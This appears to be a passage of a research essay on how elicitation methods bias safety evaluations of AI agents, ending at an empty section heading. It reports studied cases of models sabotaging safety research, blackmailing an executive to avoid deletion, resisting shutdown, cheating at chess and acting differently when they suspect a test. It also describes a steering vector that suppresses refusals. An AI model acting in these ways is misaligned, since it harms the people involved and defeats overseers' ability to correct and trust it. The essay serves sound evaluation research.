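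Sehwag and colleagues have some evidence that the pressure messages themselves mattered. Many harmful calls came immediately after a new message, including more than 90% of the harmful calls by GPT-4o and by Qwen 3 8B. When the agents explained their choice, they often cited the pressure. But any message telling the agent to carry on might have prompted another decision, and an agent's explanation may not reveal the real cause. Comparing the pressure messages with 12 neutral reminders would separate the effect of pressure from the effect of being prompted again.

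Giving an agent extra opportunities to fail can be a reasonable way to test it. An agent that works all day has many chances to do harm, so its owner may care most about the probability of at least one failure in a long session. The evaluator then has to report the number of opportunities, because an agent with a 10% failure rate on a single opportunity can have a 47% chance of failing at least once in six.

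### An auditor with instructions to find failures

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research at an AI company. It used an auditor model, as Lynch and colleagues did, and the auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers originally instructed the auditor to convince the model that the task was against its interests, so that the model would sabotage it without the user noticing. For a set of scenarios about ordinary AI research, they compared this with a "No Pressure" version, which removed that instruction and replaced the description of what a misaligned model would do with a note that the task was benign.

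The comparison can't show how much the instruction raises the rate of sabotage, because the researchers found no sabotage. Without the instruction, the pre-release Opus 4.5 refused the task slightly more often and Sonnet 4.5 refused it less often. The subject of the research had a much larger effect on refusals. Both models refused far more often when the research aimed, for instance, to make models less inclined to preserve themselves or report wrongdoing. Removing the threat that the research would change the model itself did not change the overall refusal rate.

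An auditor told to find failures may change the task being tested. Souly and colleagues describe a scenario about improving a model's mathematics, which the auditor turned into one about solving students' homework for them instead of teaching them, and some models refused. An evaluator who counted refusals would be comparing two different requests instead of the same request with and without pressure.

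The auditor in this study could also give the agent extra chances to fail by returning to an earlier point in the conversation and trying another approach, especially after a refusal. If each of three independent attempts has a 10% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 27%. Souly and colleagues therefore report separate results for the last attempt, for any attempt and for the average over attempts. For agents working alone, they also had the auditor send at least five automatic reminders before starting again. After two or three reminders, the pre-release Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 sometimes reconsidered whether a task they had refused was harmful and began it, so persistence can change an agent's behaviour as well as give it another chance to fail.

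The case study also shows that an aggressive test can produce false failures. The judge, another language model, flagged a small share of runs as sabotage. People reviewed a sample of the flagged runs and decided that every one was a false alarm, usually because the agent had given a reasonable justification for a poor choice.

### A more failure-prone model

Changing the model can raise the failure rate as much as heavy pressure does. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on the same 904 scenarios, covering behaviours such as honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of human oversight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 90.0% of them and Mistral Large 3 passed 42.8%. If everything short of a pass counts as a failure, switching from Claude to Mistral raises the failure rate from 10% to 57% and multiplies the odds of failure by 12.

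An older model from the same developer is a less drastic substitute. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pass 20% of the scenarios, twice the share for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o failed to pass 36%, compared with 13% for GPT-5.2.

These rates depend on the scoring and the design of the scenarios. The judge scored each run from 1 to 5, and only a 4 or 5 was a pass, so borderline runs count as failures to pass. When Petrova and Burden compared the judge with human raters on 50 scenarios, the two agreed on whether a run was a pass, borderline or a failure 70% of the time. Some scenarios add another round of persuasion only if the model first shows signs of giving way, so models that resist less get more opportunities to fail.

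Which model fails most often may depend on the scenario. In the chip-purchase environment of Järviniemi and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in 59% of runs and Llama 3.3 70B in 0.3%. In another environment, where the agent reviews transcripts from copies of itself and should stop a deployment if it finds cheating, Haiku 4.5 failed in 0.5% of runs and Llama 3.3 70B in more than 99%. The researchers note that many models often failed to read all the transcripts. A model may therefore fail often because it is less competent, which would make it a poor substitute for a capable agent that misbehaves knowingly.

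### Small changes in wording

Rewording a prompt is the easiest form of elicitation and one of the least predictable. Järviniemi and colleagues found that minor changes, such as phrasing the user's request differently, had practically no influence on failures. Large effects came from changes to the substance, such as how serious an alert had to be before the agent should escalate it, or whether a message about a security incident sounded theatrical.

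Changing a few words can also raise failure rates substantially. Sehwag and colleagues repeated their test after giving the harmful tools harmless-sounding names. In one case, they replaced a name that mentioned forcing privilege escalation with one that mentioned direct log access. The tools did the same things, and the instructions still forbade their use and described the harm. The average score under maximum pressure rose from 46.9% to 64.2%, roughly doubling the odds. For o4-mini it rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, a much larger increase than the pressure messages had caused. For Gemini 2.0 Flash it rose by less than one percentage point.

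In tests by Järviniemi and colleagues, adding irrelevant material to an environment made Anthropic's models fail more often and Meta's models less often, and made almost no difference to Google's. An evaluator who adds realistic clutter to a scenario therefore can't assume it will affect every model in a comparison the same way.

### When pressure no longer works

Elicitation can also fail completely. Järviniemi and colleagues modified their environments to produce failures, but 74 of the 253 combinations of model and environment produced none. GPT-5 had no failures in 5,309 runs across ten of the 11 environments. In the other environment, it failed to flag an incorrect automated decision in 30% of runs, possibly because it was confused about the task. Claude Opus 4.5 never failed in nine environments. For six of the 23 models, the researchers had too little evidence to say whether factors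 affecting what an agent stands to gain mattered more than other factors.

Newer models differ in the same way. In Lynch and colleagues' research-sabotage scenario, most models never tampered with the experiment, but Gemini 3.1 Pro often did.

A model may resist pressure because its developer trained the unwanted behaviour out of it or because it recognises the test. Järviniemi and colleagues searched some of the transcripts for signs of suspicion. In an environment where the agent handles a company's email, Opus 4.5 suspected or considered that it was in a test in 69% of the transcripts they checked, and its failure rate was 6%. Stronger pressure can increase this suspicion. Among the Claude 4.5 models, goal conflicts and threats raised the odds of such remarks, but at most doubled them.

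Suspicion is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the three environments with Slack messages, Opus 4.5 said it suspected a test in only 4% of 787 runs and still never failed, though a model can suspect a test without saying so. The researchers considered estimating how suspicion affects failures with other factors held fixed, but their data did not provide strong evidence either way.

If a model never fails under any of these pressures, the evaluator can put an upper limit on its failure rate but can't use the same scenarios to measure whether a fix has lowered it.

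## What goes wrong when elicitation is chosen to produce power?

Searching for a condition in which the agent fails often can make a useless fix look effective, and rerunning the chosen condition removes only part of this bias. The evaluator can also end up measuring a different behaviour from the one of interest, or favouring fixes that work only under pressure. The search can also make the model it was run on look worse than other models.

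### The best of twenty prompts

Suppose an evaluator wants a prompt that makes an agent fail more often than its ordinary 10%. The evaluator writes 20 prompts, runs each one 20 times and keeps the one with the most failures. If none of the prompts changes the true failure rate of 10%, the one kept will still show 4.8 failures on average, a measured rate of about 24%. When the evaluator runs it again, the expected rate is 10%.

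Statisticians call this fall regression to the mean. The winning prompt won by luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to new runs.

The fall looks like a treatment effect if the evaluator uses the pilot as the control arm. Suppose the evaluator applies a fix that does nothing and runs the prompt another 20 times. The pilot had about five failures and the new runs have about two. The fall is significant by Fisher's exact test in about 8% of such experiments, compared with 0.6% if the evaluator had picked a prompt at random. Adding runs to the treatment arm alone raises this false-positive rate. If that arm is large enough to measure the 10% failure rate almost exactly, six failures in the pilot are enough for a significant difference, and the prompt with the most failures out of the 20 has at least six about 20% of the time.

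Larger pilots shrink the bias but don't remove it. With 100 runs of each prompt, the prompt with the most failures still shows a failure rate of about 16% on average. But a pilot of 20 runs per prompt is good enough for finding a strong prompt. If one of the 20 prompts has a true rate of 40%, it will have more failures than any other in about 88% of pilots.

The remedy is to use the pilot only to choose the prompt, then discard its counts and collect new runs for both arms. This takes few runs if the elicitation really works, since 79 per arm are enough to detect a fall from 40% to 20%.

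### A condition that suits one arm

Fresh runs don't help if the chosen condition itself favours one arm. Järviniemi and colleagues describe how this can happen, through what they call circular analysis. A researcher builds a scenario in which someone threatens to shut the agent down, and sees no failures. The researcher keeps rewriting the scenario until failures appear, then removes the threat, and the failure rate drops. But the researcher adjusted every other detail with the threat in place, so almost any change to the final version would probably have lowered the rate. The drop therefore doesn't show that the agent was protecting itself.

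For example, suppose the exact wording of a scenario has unpredictable effects. One version in 20 makes the agent fail in 40% of runs, the others make it fail in 2%, and the threat makes no difference. The researcher finds a 40% version and deletes the threat. The new version has a one-in-20 chance of being another 40% version, so its expected failure rate is 3.9%. The drop from 40% to about 4% will persist however many fresh runs the researcher does, but deleting an irrelevant paragraph would have had the same expected effect.

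Tests of fixes have the same weakness. An evaluator who rewrites a scenario until the old agent fails has found a particular wording on which that particular agent fails. Retraining the agent or adding a sentence to its prompt may stop it from failing on that wording, even if the change has nothing to do with safety.

A placebo arm, which changes the agent or the prompt by a similar amount in an irrelevant way, can reveal this by showing how much of the fall would have happened anyway. In *Position*, a paper on the standard of evidence in research on misaligned models, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on unpopular aesthetic preferences and, separately, on scatological text. Neither dataset was harmful, yet a judge rated 5.9% and 4.5% of the models' coherent answers as misaligned. Training on almost anything unusual may therefore move a low failure rate by several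 points, which is a reason to include a placebo arm when the fix is retraining.

Järviniemi and colleagues took two precautions against circular analysis when they modified their environments to produce failures. They tested each modification on randomly drawn settings of their 12 factors, some with a threat and some without, and looked for changes that raised the average failure rate across all the settings. They also drew the models at random instead of adjusting the environments to one model.

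These precautions remove most of the advantage that the version with the threat, or any one model, would otherwise have had. A modification that worked only in combination with a threat would raise the average less than one that worked everywhere. The comparison between runs with and without a threat is therefore reasonably fair.

Even with these precautions, the environments aren't typical, because the researchers kept the versions in which models failed. The factors may therefore have different effects in ordinary use. The researchers think their precautions help with construct validity (whether a test measures what it is meant to measure) but not with ecological validity (whether the result holds in natural settings). They add that it is hard to tell how well the precautions worked.

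### Failures with a different cause

Pressure can raise the failure count by making the agent obey, play a role or misunderstand, and the evaluator may have set out to study a different tendency.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those attempts seemed to succeed until the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues think researchers who write elaborate scenarios for language models may be doing something similar.

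The simplest alternative explanation is that the model is obeying its instructions. Some studies prompt a model to achieve its goal at all costs, and the model then does something harmful to achieve it. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless cover story. For example, a model might be told to recommend one dessert and also learn that another is better. If it wavers between them, it is behaving like a model that wavers between finishing its task and letting someone shut it down, but nobody would call the dessert case dangerous.

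A model may also be playing a role. Summerfield and colleagues point out that an actor who plays a gangster convincingly is not revealing a wish to hurt anyone. The performance also doesn't predict what the actor does offstage. Järviniemi and colleagues accept that their search for failures may have made models role-play more strongly.

The third possibility is that the model is confused. Gupta and colleagues discuss an experiment in which models sabotaged their shutdown mechanism, even when told to allow the shutdown. Other researchers later traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task.

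The cause matters because a test with many failures has the power to detect only fixes that address what is causing them. Suppose 30 points of a 40% failure rate come from ambiguous instructions. Clearer instructions would lower the rate to 10%, a drop that takes only 29 runs per arm to detect. That result would provide no evidence about whether the model tends to resist shutdown.

Changing one feature at a time can separate some of these explanations. If a model is protecting itself, removing the threat should make it misbehave less. If the scenario is just cleverly manipulating the model, the threat may not matter. In another example, from Järviniemi and colleagues, a model interferes less with its own shutdown after being retrained to fix the problem. It may care less about being shut down, or it may have become less willing to interfere with anything that people have set up. Both explanations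 fit the data, but they predict different behaviour when a threat to the model doesn't look like a shutdown. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest comparing runs in which interference would change the outcome with runs in which it wouldn't.

### A fix that works only in the test

Even if the elicited failures are genuine, the fix may work better or worse on them than on ordinary failures. An experiment in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the failures can change with the style of the test.

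They used Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditor model invents a situation and plays everyone in it except the agent. In their modified version, the auditor drafts four versions of each move. A copy of the model under test points out what looks artificial in each, and the auditor revises them. After two rounds of this, the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. A judge then scores the whole conversation for misconduct.

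The more realistic audits raised the average misconduct score for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and lowered it for GPT-5.5, although the audits had become longer, subtler and more gradual for all four models. GPT-5.5's misconduct in the standard audits came largely from drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when it had found documented wrongdoing, someone had bluntly ordered it to stand down, and it could reach no one else. The realistic audits never produced that combination, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels instead. Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests that the standard audits made openly, but often went along with harm when a plausible manager made it part of routine work.

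Suppose a developer trains GPT-5.5 to stop contacting regulators. The standard audits would show a large improvement and the realistic ones almost none, because the model already rarely fails in the realistic ones. If a developer instead trained Sonnet 4.6 to notice harm inside routine work, the standard audits could miss the benefit, because the model already refuses in them. A developer who picked the test with the most failures would use the standard audits for GPT-5.5 and the realistic ones for Sonnet 4.6. For GPT-5.5, this would probably exaggerate the benefit in ordinary use.

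Each step towards realism tends to move the conversation away from the situation the evaluator wanted to test. For GPT-5.5, a score for how closely the audit followed its instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the model's misconduct also fell in the audits that stayed on plan, so this drift doesn't explain all of the decrease.

### Scenarios tuned to one model

The example with the 40% version also applies to comparisons between models. Suppose two models each fail in 40% of runs with one version in 20 and in 2% with the rest, but the versions that cause frequent failures are different for each model. An evaluator searches for a version on which model A fails, then tests both models on it. Model A fails in 40% of runs and model B in about 4%, so B looks ten times safer, although the two are equally prone to failure overall.

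Lynch and colleagues searched deliberately for failures, and they warn about this in their own results. They developed the research-sabotage scenario mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini often sabotaged the experiment secretly, but Opus 4.5 never did, so developing a scenario on a model doesn't guarantee that it will fail there. But nobody had adapted the scenario to the ten other models tested, so their low rates of secret sabotage are less informative than they seem.

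The ranking also depends on which behaviour the judge counts as a failure. Most models in this scenario sometimes blocked or altered the experiment without permission but told the team. If that also counts, Gemini's failures rise from 11 to 19 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6's from 0 to 13, Sonnet 4.6's from 0 to 11, and Opus 4.5's from 0 to 8. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 then fail more often than Opus 4.5, the model on which the researchers developed the scenario, so any advantage other models gained from not being used in the search was too small to show here.

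For a fairer comparison, an evaluator can search for failures on each model separately, with the same number of attempts, then rerun the scenarios the search finds. This compares the worst behaviour found with a given amount of effort, which is useful to know but differs from the models' ordinary failure rates. The evaluator can also test all the models on scenarios developed with a model outside the comparison, although these may by chance suit some of the models better than others.

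### Does stronger elicitation look more like a test?

Scenarios that produce more failures often look less like ordinary use. There is weaker evidence that models detect this difference and that detecting it changes their behavior.

There are two common ways to measure whether a model recognises a test. The judge can look for remarks about being tested in the model's reasoning, but this misses cases where the model recognises the test without mentioning it. Or the evaluator can show the model one transcript from a test and one from real use, and ask which is which. Souly and colleagues did this with transcripts from their own institute's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Ahlqvist and colleagues regard the remarks as a lower limit on recognition and the comparison as closer to an upper limit. Summerfield and colleagues object to the comparison because a model that can sort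 transcripts written by others may not apply that ability to its own situation.

By the second measure, standard Petri audits are easy to spot. If the models could not tell the difference, they would pick the audit as the more realistic transcript half the time. Opus 4.8 did so 2% of the time with standard audits and 7% with the more realistic ones. The figures were 10% and 26% for Sonnet 4.6, 1% and 6% for GPT-5.5, and 14% and 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

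Ahlqvist and colleagues also tested what happens when an evaluator selects for failures. They gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30 for several attempts at the same situation, at roughly the same cost as the realistic audits, and then picked the attempt with the highest misconduct score. For all three models tested this way, the selected attempts scored higher on misconduct than the realistic audits but were much easier to identify as tests. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, they also contained more remarks about being tested. The selected attempts were three to five times as long as a standard audit, which may be part of the reason.

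Järviniemi and colleagues found a smaller effect when they varied single features. Goal conflicts and threats at most doubled the odds that a Claude 4.5 model would mention a test, and much subtler hints, such as whether someone would review the agent's work, had effects of similar size. Both results surprised the researchers, so an evaluator can't judge by intuition which features will make a scenario look like a test.

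The evidence on how recognition affects behaviour is mixed. In a separate experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues, greater realism lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's average score for remarks about being tested from 24 to 2 on a 100-point scale, and raised its misconduct score from 23 to 36. This would fit a model that behaves better when it suspects a test, but the audits had also become subtler, which alone might explain the increase. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite a study of Gemini agents in which sabotage fell almost to zero when the environments were more realistic and contained fewer nudges to misbehave, so either change could explain the drop.

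In 12 of Lynch and colleagues' 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked that it might be in a test, which was more often than any other model did. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 45 points either way. If the true rates were 58% and 50%, detecting the difference would take about 560 runs with the remark and 560 without it. We can't tell from these runs whether suspicion makes Gemini more likely to sabotage the experiment, makes it less likely to, or has no effect.

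An agent's ability to recognise tests can bias the measured effect of a fix even if the evaluator never changes the scenario. Suppose an agent recognises half of its test runs as tests and behaves perfectly in those, but fails in 20% of the rest. Its measured failure rate is 10%. After retraining, it recognises three-quarters of the test runs and still fails in 20% of the rest. The measured rate falls to 5%, and 432 runs of each version will usually detect the change. In real use, where there is no test to recognise, both versions fail 20% of the time.

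### A model chosen because it blackmails

The main demonstration of Prism, which appeared in July 2026, illustrates several of these problems. Prism is a set of instructions and helper agents that Claude Code uses to plan, run and analyse experiments on safety tests. The demonstration examines a scenario in which a model reads a company's email and learns that an executive is about to delete the model and is having an affair. The test measures how often the model uses the affair to stop him.

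The researcher in charge suggested GPT-4.1 because it blackmails in about 70% of runs, whereas many Anthropic models never do. In a first round of 20 runs each, four Claude models never blackmailed, so no change to the prompt could have lowered their rates. With GPT-4.1, it seemed that a change could either raise or lower the rate.

The 70% figure came from the scenario's built-in scorer, which counts a run as blackmail only if the model writes directly to the executive, uses the word "blackmail" or "leverage", and a grading model judges it to be blackmail. When Prism had another model read the emails for any use of the affair as leverage, that model found it in all 20 runs of the first round. The researcher had therefore chosen a model for its useful failure rate when it was already close to the maximum rate for the behaviour of interest.

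Prism then tested whether a sentence praising independent work encouraged the blackmail. It ran three prompts 40 times each: the original, one without the sentence, and a placebo that replaced the sentence with a neutral one of about the same length. GPT-4.1 used the affair as leverage in 85% of runs with the original prompt, 88% without the sentence and 90% with the placebo.

The form of the blackmail seemed to change. Explicit threats to the executive fell from 30% of runs to 12% without the sentence encouraging independent work. But they also fell to 10% with the placebo, so the sentence's content probably had little to do with it. Neither fall was significant after a correction for the 12 comparisons in the analysis. Without the placebo arm, an evaluator could easily have attributed the fall to removing the sentence.

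A later experiment that removed three instructions together found a much larger change, with 50 runs per arm. One of the instructions told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

| Measure | Original prompt | Three instructions removed | Runs per arm to detect the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in scorer finds blackmail | 78% | 26% | 11 |
| Leverage aimed at the executive | 74% | 26% | 14 |
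| Leverage of any kind | 96% | 90% | 280 |

The last column applies the two-arm formula to the measured rates. With the new prompt, GPT-4.1 was still almost always willing to use the affair, but it now tended to tell a sympathetic colleague and urge him to pressure the executive. The built-in scorer did not detect this. A developer who relied on it could have run about a dozen tests per arm and concluded that the new prompt prevented two-thirds of the blackmail.

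This experiment had no placebo arm, so it doesn't show that the content of the three instructions caused the fall. The fall is too large to be chance, but any edit of that size might have caused some of it. The investigation also covers only one scenario, in which the model writes a single reply and no tool carries out its actions.

Another of its results disappeared when Prism repeated the comparison. Removing the instruction about pursuing goals had seemed to reduce how often Claude Opus 4.6 resisted being shut down, from 88% of runs to 55%. In the repeat, which used 60 runs per arm and a more reliable judge, the rates were 78% with the instruction and 75% without it. The first judge had been only moderately reliable, and an investigation with many comparisons will produce a few striking results by chance.

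The choice of judge can make an even bigger difference when failures are rare. Gupta and colleagues scored one fixed set of answers several times and measured misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge model and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted as misaligned. An evaluator who tries several judges and keeps the one that finds the most failures is making the same kind of selection as one who tries several prompts and keeps the one that produces the most failures.

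### Proof that a failure can happen

Summerfield and colleagues think the methods in much of the research on scheming are too weak to support its conclusions. They object that researchers rely on striking examples, often omit control conditions, and describe models as if they had human motives. They also criticize an earlier version of the blackmail scenario, whose designers had closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. The result therefore shows that the model can produce blackmail, but reveals little about how inclined it is to blackmail or how often it would do so in real use.

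Many researchers would reply that they were only trying to find out whether the failure can happen. Summerfield and colleagues themselves quote researchers who simulated insider trading and said they drew no conclusions about how likely the behaviour is, treating it as "an existence proof". Lynch and colleagues say they want concrete examples of failures that developers can then measure and guard against.

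Trying a thousand prompts and reporting the worst result is legitimate if the claim is only that a failure can happen. That claim doesn't require a control arm or a precise failure rate. But the failure has to be real, so someone should read the transcript, check that the prompt didn't simply ask for the behaviour, and rule out an error by the judge.

Those checks matter more when the failure is rare. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a study of models that play chess against a strong program and sometimes cheat by altering the board. They accept the study's finding that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. The study also reported an 8% hacking rate for a DeepSeek model, but it counted unexpected moves as hacks, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. A few bad moves could therefore make up much of the 8%.

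Gupta and colleagues propose matching the evidence to the claim. Behavioural evidence shows that a model does something at a certain rate in a given setting, as scored by a given judge. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour causes harm in plausible conditions of use, and still does when the wording and setting vary. Causal evidence shows why the model does it, and requires experiments that rule out other explanations. They think behavioural evidence can be enough to justify monitoring, further research or a disclosure by the developer, but that restricting a model's use requires stronger evidence.

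Gupta and colleagues also consider the objection that waiting for better evidence is dangerous. Industries have delayed regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels by demanding more evidence, and the risks from AI may be just as hard to measure in advance. Gupta and colleagues agree that people may have to act on weak evidence, but they don't think people should describe it as strong.

The main difficulty with the existence-proof defence is that readers tend to forget its limits. According to Summerfield and colleagues, people often cite a report that GPT-4 tricked a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. They less often mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model. The same thing can happen inside a company. A safety team finds a prompt that makes its agent fail in 40% of runs, the developers apply a fix, and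 the rate on that prompt drops to 5%. The first result shows that the failure was possible. To claim that the fix made the agent safer, the team has to test the fixed agent with fresh runs on scenarios chosen without regard to the old agent's failures.

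## Can an elicited rate be converted back to an ordinary one?

An evaluator can convert an elicited failure rate to an ordinary one by weighting each elicited run according to how likely it would have been in ordinary use, or by measuring failures at several strengths of elicitation and extrapolating to none. In published tests, which mostly used single replies, these methods have found the approximate size of failure rates far too low to measure directly. They offer little or no advantage for showing that a failure rate has fallen from 10% to 5%.

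Showing that a rate has halved takes much more accuracy. To detect a halving with 80% power, the evaluator has to estimate each rate to within a factor of about 1.4, with 95% confidence. (The natural logarithm of 2, 0.69, has to equal 2.80 standard errors, so the standard error is 0.25 for the log of the ratio and 0.175 for the log of each rate.) An estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten can distinguish a failure rate of about one in 10,000 runs from one in ten million, which may be enough to delay a release. But if it puts a rate at 10%, the true rate could be 1%. A bias that multiplies the rates with and without a fix by the same factor would cancel in their ratio, but the fix can change the bias as well as the rate.

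### Weighting each failure

Importance sampling draws runs from a condition in which failures are common and then corrects for the change. Each failure gets a weight:

w = (probability of the run in the ordinary condition) / (probability of the run under elicitation)

The estimated ordinary failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs, including those without a failure. If elicitation makes a particular run five times as likely, that run counts a fifth as much, which offsets its appearing more often. On average the estimate equals the ordinary rate, and the evaluator doesn't have to assume that the odds ratio or any other measure stays constant.

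Suppose an agent fails in 1% of ordinary runs and 30% of elicited ones, and elicitation makes every possible failure 30 times as likely. Each elicited failure then has a weight of 1/30. An ordinary run has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. For an elicited run, the average squared score is 0.3 × (1/30)² = 0.00033, and subtracting 0.01² leaves a variance of 0.00023. This is about 42 times lower than for an ordinary run, so 100 elicited runs give as precise an estimate as about 4,200 ordinary ones.

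Now suppose the agent has two kinds of failure, each of which occurs in 0.5% of ordinary runs. One is breaking a rule to meet a deadline, and elicitation raises its rate to 29.95%. The other is deleting a file through carelessness, and its rate falls to 0.05% because pressure makes the agent more careful. The total elicited rate is still 30%, but each careless deletion now has a weight of 10. These rare, heavily weighted failures raise the variance to 0.05, about five times that of plain sampling.

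The evaluator may not notice that the estimate is wrong. In 1,000 elicited runs, the evaluator has a 61% chance of seeing no careless deletions. The estimate is then about 0.5%, half the true rate, with an apparent 95% confidence interval of 0.45% to 0.55%. The evaluator has a 30% chance of seeing exactly one, which raises the estimate to about 1.5%. The estimates average 1% over many experiments, but hardly any experiment gives an estimate close to 1%.

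Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They warn that searching for ways to make failures more common can cause it by concentrating on a few failures that are easy to find. In the extreme case, the search finds nothing. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that searches for inputs that trigger a given output often find none when the output is extremely rare, and so estimate its probability as zero.

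*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a standard precaution, mixing some ordinary sampling into the elicited sampling. If the evaluator draws half of the runs from each condition and calculates the weights for the mixture, no weight can exceed 2. In the example with careless deletions, the variance is then 8% lower than with ordinary sampling instead of five times higher. When elicitation works well, though, mixing makes the reduction in variance smaller. In the example with equal weights, the variance falls 18-fold instead of 42-fold.

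### Why a rate of ten per cent leaves little to gain

If all failures in an arm had the same weight, importance sampling would remove one of the main risks of elicitation. Suppose a fix lowers the ordinary failure rate from 10% to 5% but the elicited rate only from 40% to 35%. Detecting the change by comparing elicited rates takes 1,468 runs per arm. Each failure has a weight of 1/4 before the fix and 1/7 after it, so the difference between the arms is mostly in the weights, and comparing the weighted rates takes only 62 runs per arm.

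Real failures have unequal weights. Importance sampling beats plain sampling only if the average squared weight of the failures, divided by the square of their average weight, is less than the elicited rate divided by the ordinary rate. That limit is 4 for a rise from 10% to 40%, and it can be higher when the ordinary rate is lower.

The table shows how much the weights can vary before the advantage disappears, if their logarithms follow a normal distribution. The spread is one standard deviation, so a factor of 3 means about two-thirds of the weights are between one-third of the median and three times the median. The last column assumes that elicitation raises or lowers each token's probability by about 5%, independently of the other tokens.

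| Ordinary rate | Elicited rate | Largest useful spread of the weights | Tokens before the spread is that large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | factor of 3.2 | 555 |
| 1% | 30% | factor of 6.3 | 1,360 |
| 1 in a million | 30% | factor of 35 | 5,045 |

The weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. Yang and colleagues point out that even modest differences at each token can accumulate over a long run and make the weights highly variable. A coding agent can write many thousands of tokens in one run, whereas a single reply may have a few hundred.

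### What an agent evaluation would need

To calculate a weight, the evaluator needs the probability of everything the agent wrote, including its reasoning, under both conditions. Developers can compute this for their own models, but outsiders who use a hosted model often can't.

The environment also has to give the same replies, such as search results and error messages, with the same probabilities after the same history in both conditions. Those probabilities then cancel in the ratio, leaving only the probabilities of the agent's tokens. If elicitation raises a tool's error rate from 1% of calls to 100%, each error multiplies the weight by 0.01. If the evaluator sends threatening messages that would never occur in ordinary use, every run that contains one has an ordinary probability of zero, so it provides no information about the ordinary rate.

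Any run that could end in failure in the ordinary condition must also be possible under elicitation, or the estimate will leave it out. In the example with the faulty tool, the elicited runs can't include failures that happen when the tool works.

If the elicitation adds pressure to the prompt, the evaluator can calculate how likely the agent's text would have been without it. But if the agent writes that it is breaking a rule because its manager threatened to replace it, that sentence would be extremely unlikely under the ordinary prompt. Most elicited failures then have weights near zero, and a few may dominate the estimate. Changing the model instead of the prompt avoids this problem.

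### Unsafe versions of the same model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered the model. They gave five small chat models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any tricks to get round the models' safety training. When Llama 3.1 8B always took its highest-scoring token, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

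To estimate these low probabilities with fewer samples, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding to its internal activations a vector that made refusals less likely. They then brought this version closer to the original by mixing the two models' probabilities for each token and by switching to the original model after a certain number of tokens. They used 10% of the requests to choose the vector's strength, the mixture and the switching point.

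The weighted estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The accuracy of such a low estimate is hard to check, because 10,000 plain samples contain only one failure on average and have a 37% chance of containing none. The comparison also leaves out requests for which plain sampling found no failures, which inflates the plain-sampling rates for the remaining requests that fail least often.

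Another test used safe but leading questions to measure how often two models flattered the user or made things up. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest for the rarest behaviour.

Even an accurate estimate for one request may not hold for a similar one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability that Qwen 2.5 7B would comply was 0.02% for the original and 45% for the most effective rewording. Importance sampling can convert an elicited rate to an ordinary one for a given prompt, but an evaluator still has to sample the prompts users will write.

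All of these tests used single replies from models without extended reasoning. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns, which multiplies the ratios for each turn to get the weight, but they leave testing it to future work. Their switching technique might help with agents, because only the tokens before the switch affect the weight. An evaluator could use the unsafe model for the decision of interest and the original model for everything else, but would need to know where in the run that decision occurs.

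Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events. Their method adjusts the model's trained parameters step by step to make the event more likely, and limits the adjustment when the importance weights become unstable. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, such as the appearance of certain tokens, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the work of adjusting the parameters.

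With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2 Small, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were within 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of 16) of the truth, on average. That is impressive for events that plain sampling would almost never find, but far from the factor of 1.4 needed to detect a halving. The two test models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the events were properties of the text the models wrote, although Yang and colleagues describe their subject as failures of agents.

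### Sampling only from the original model

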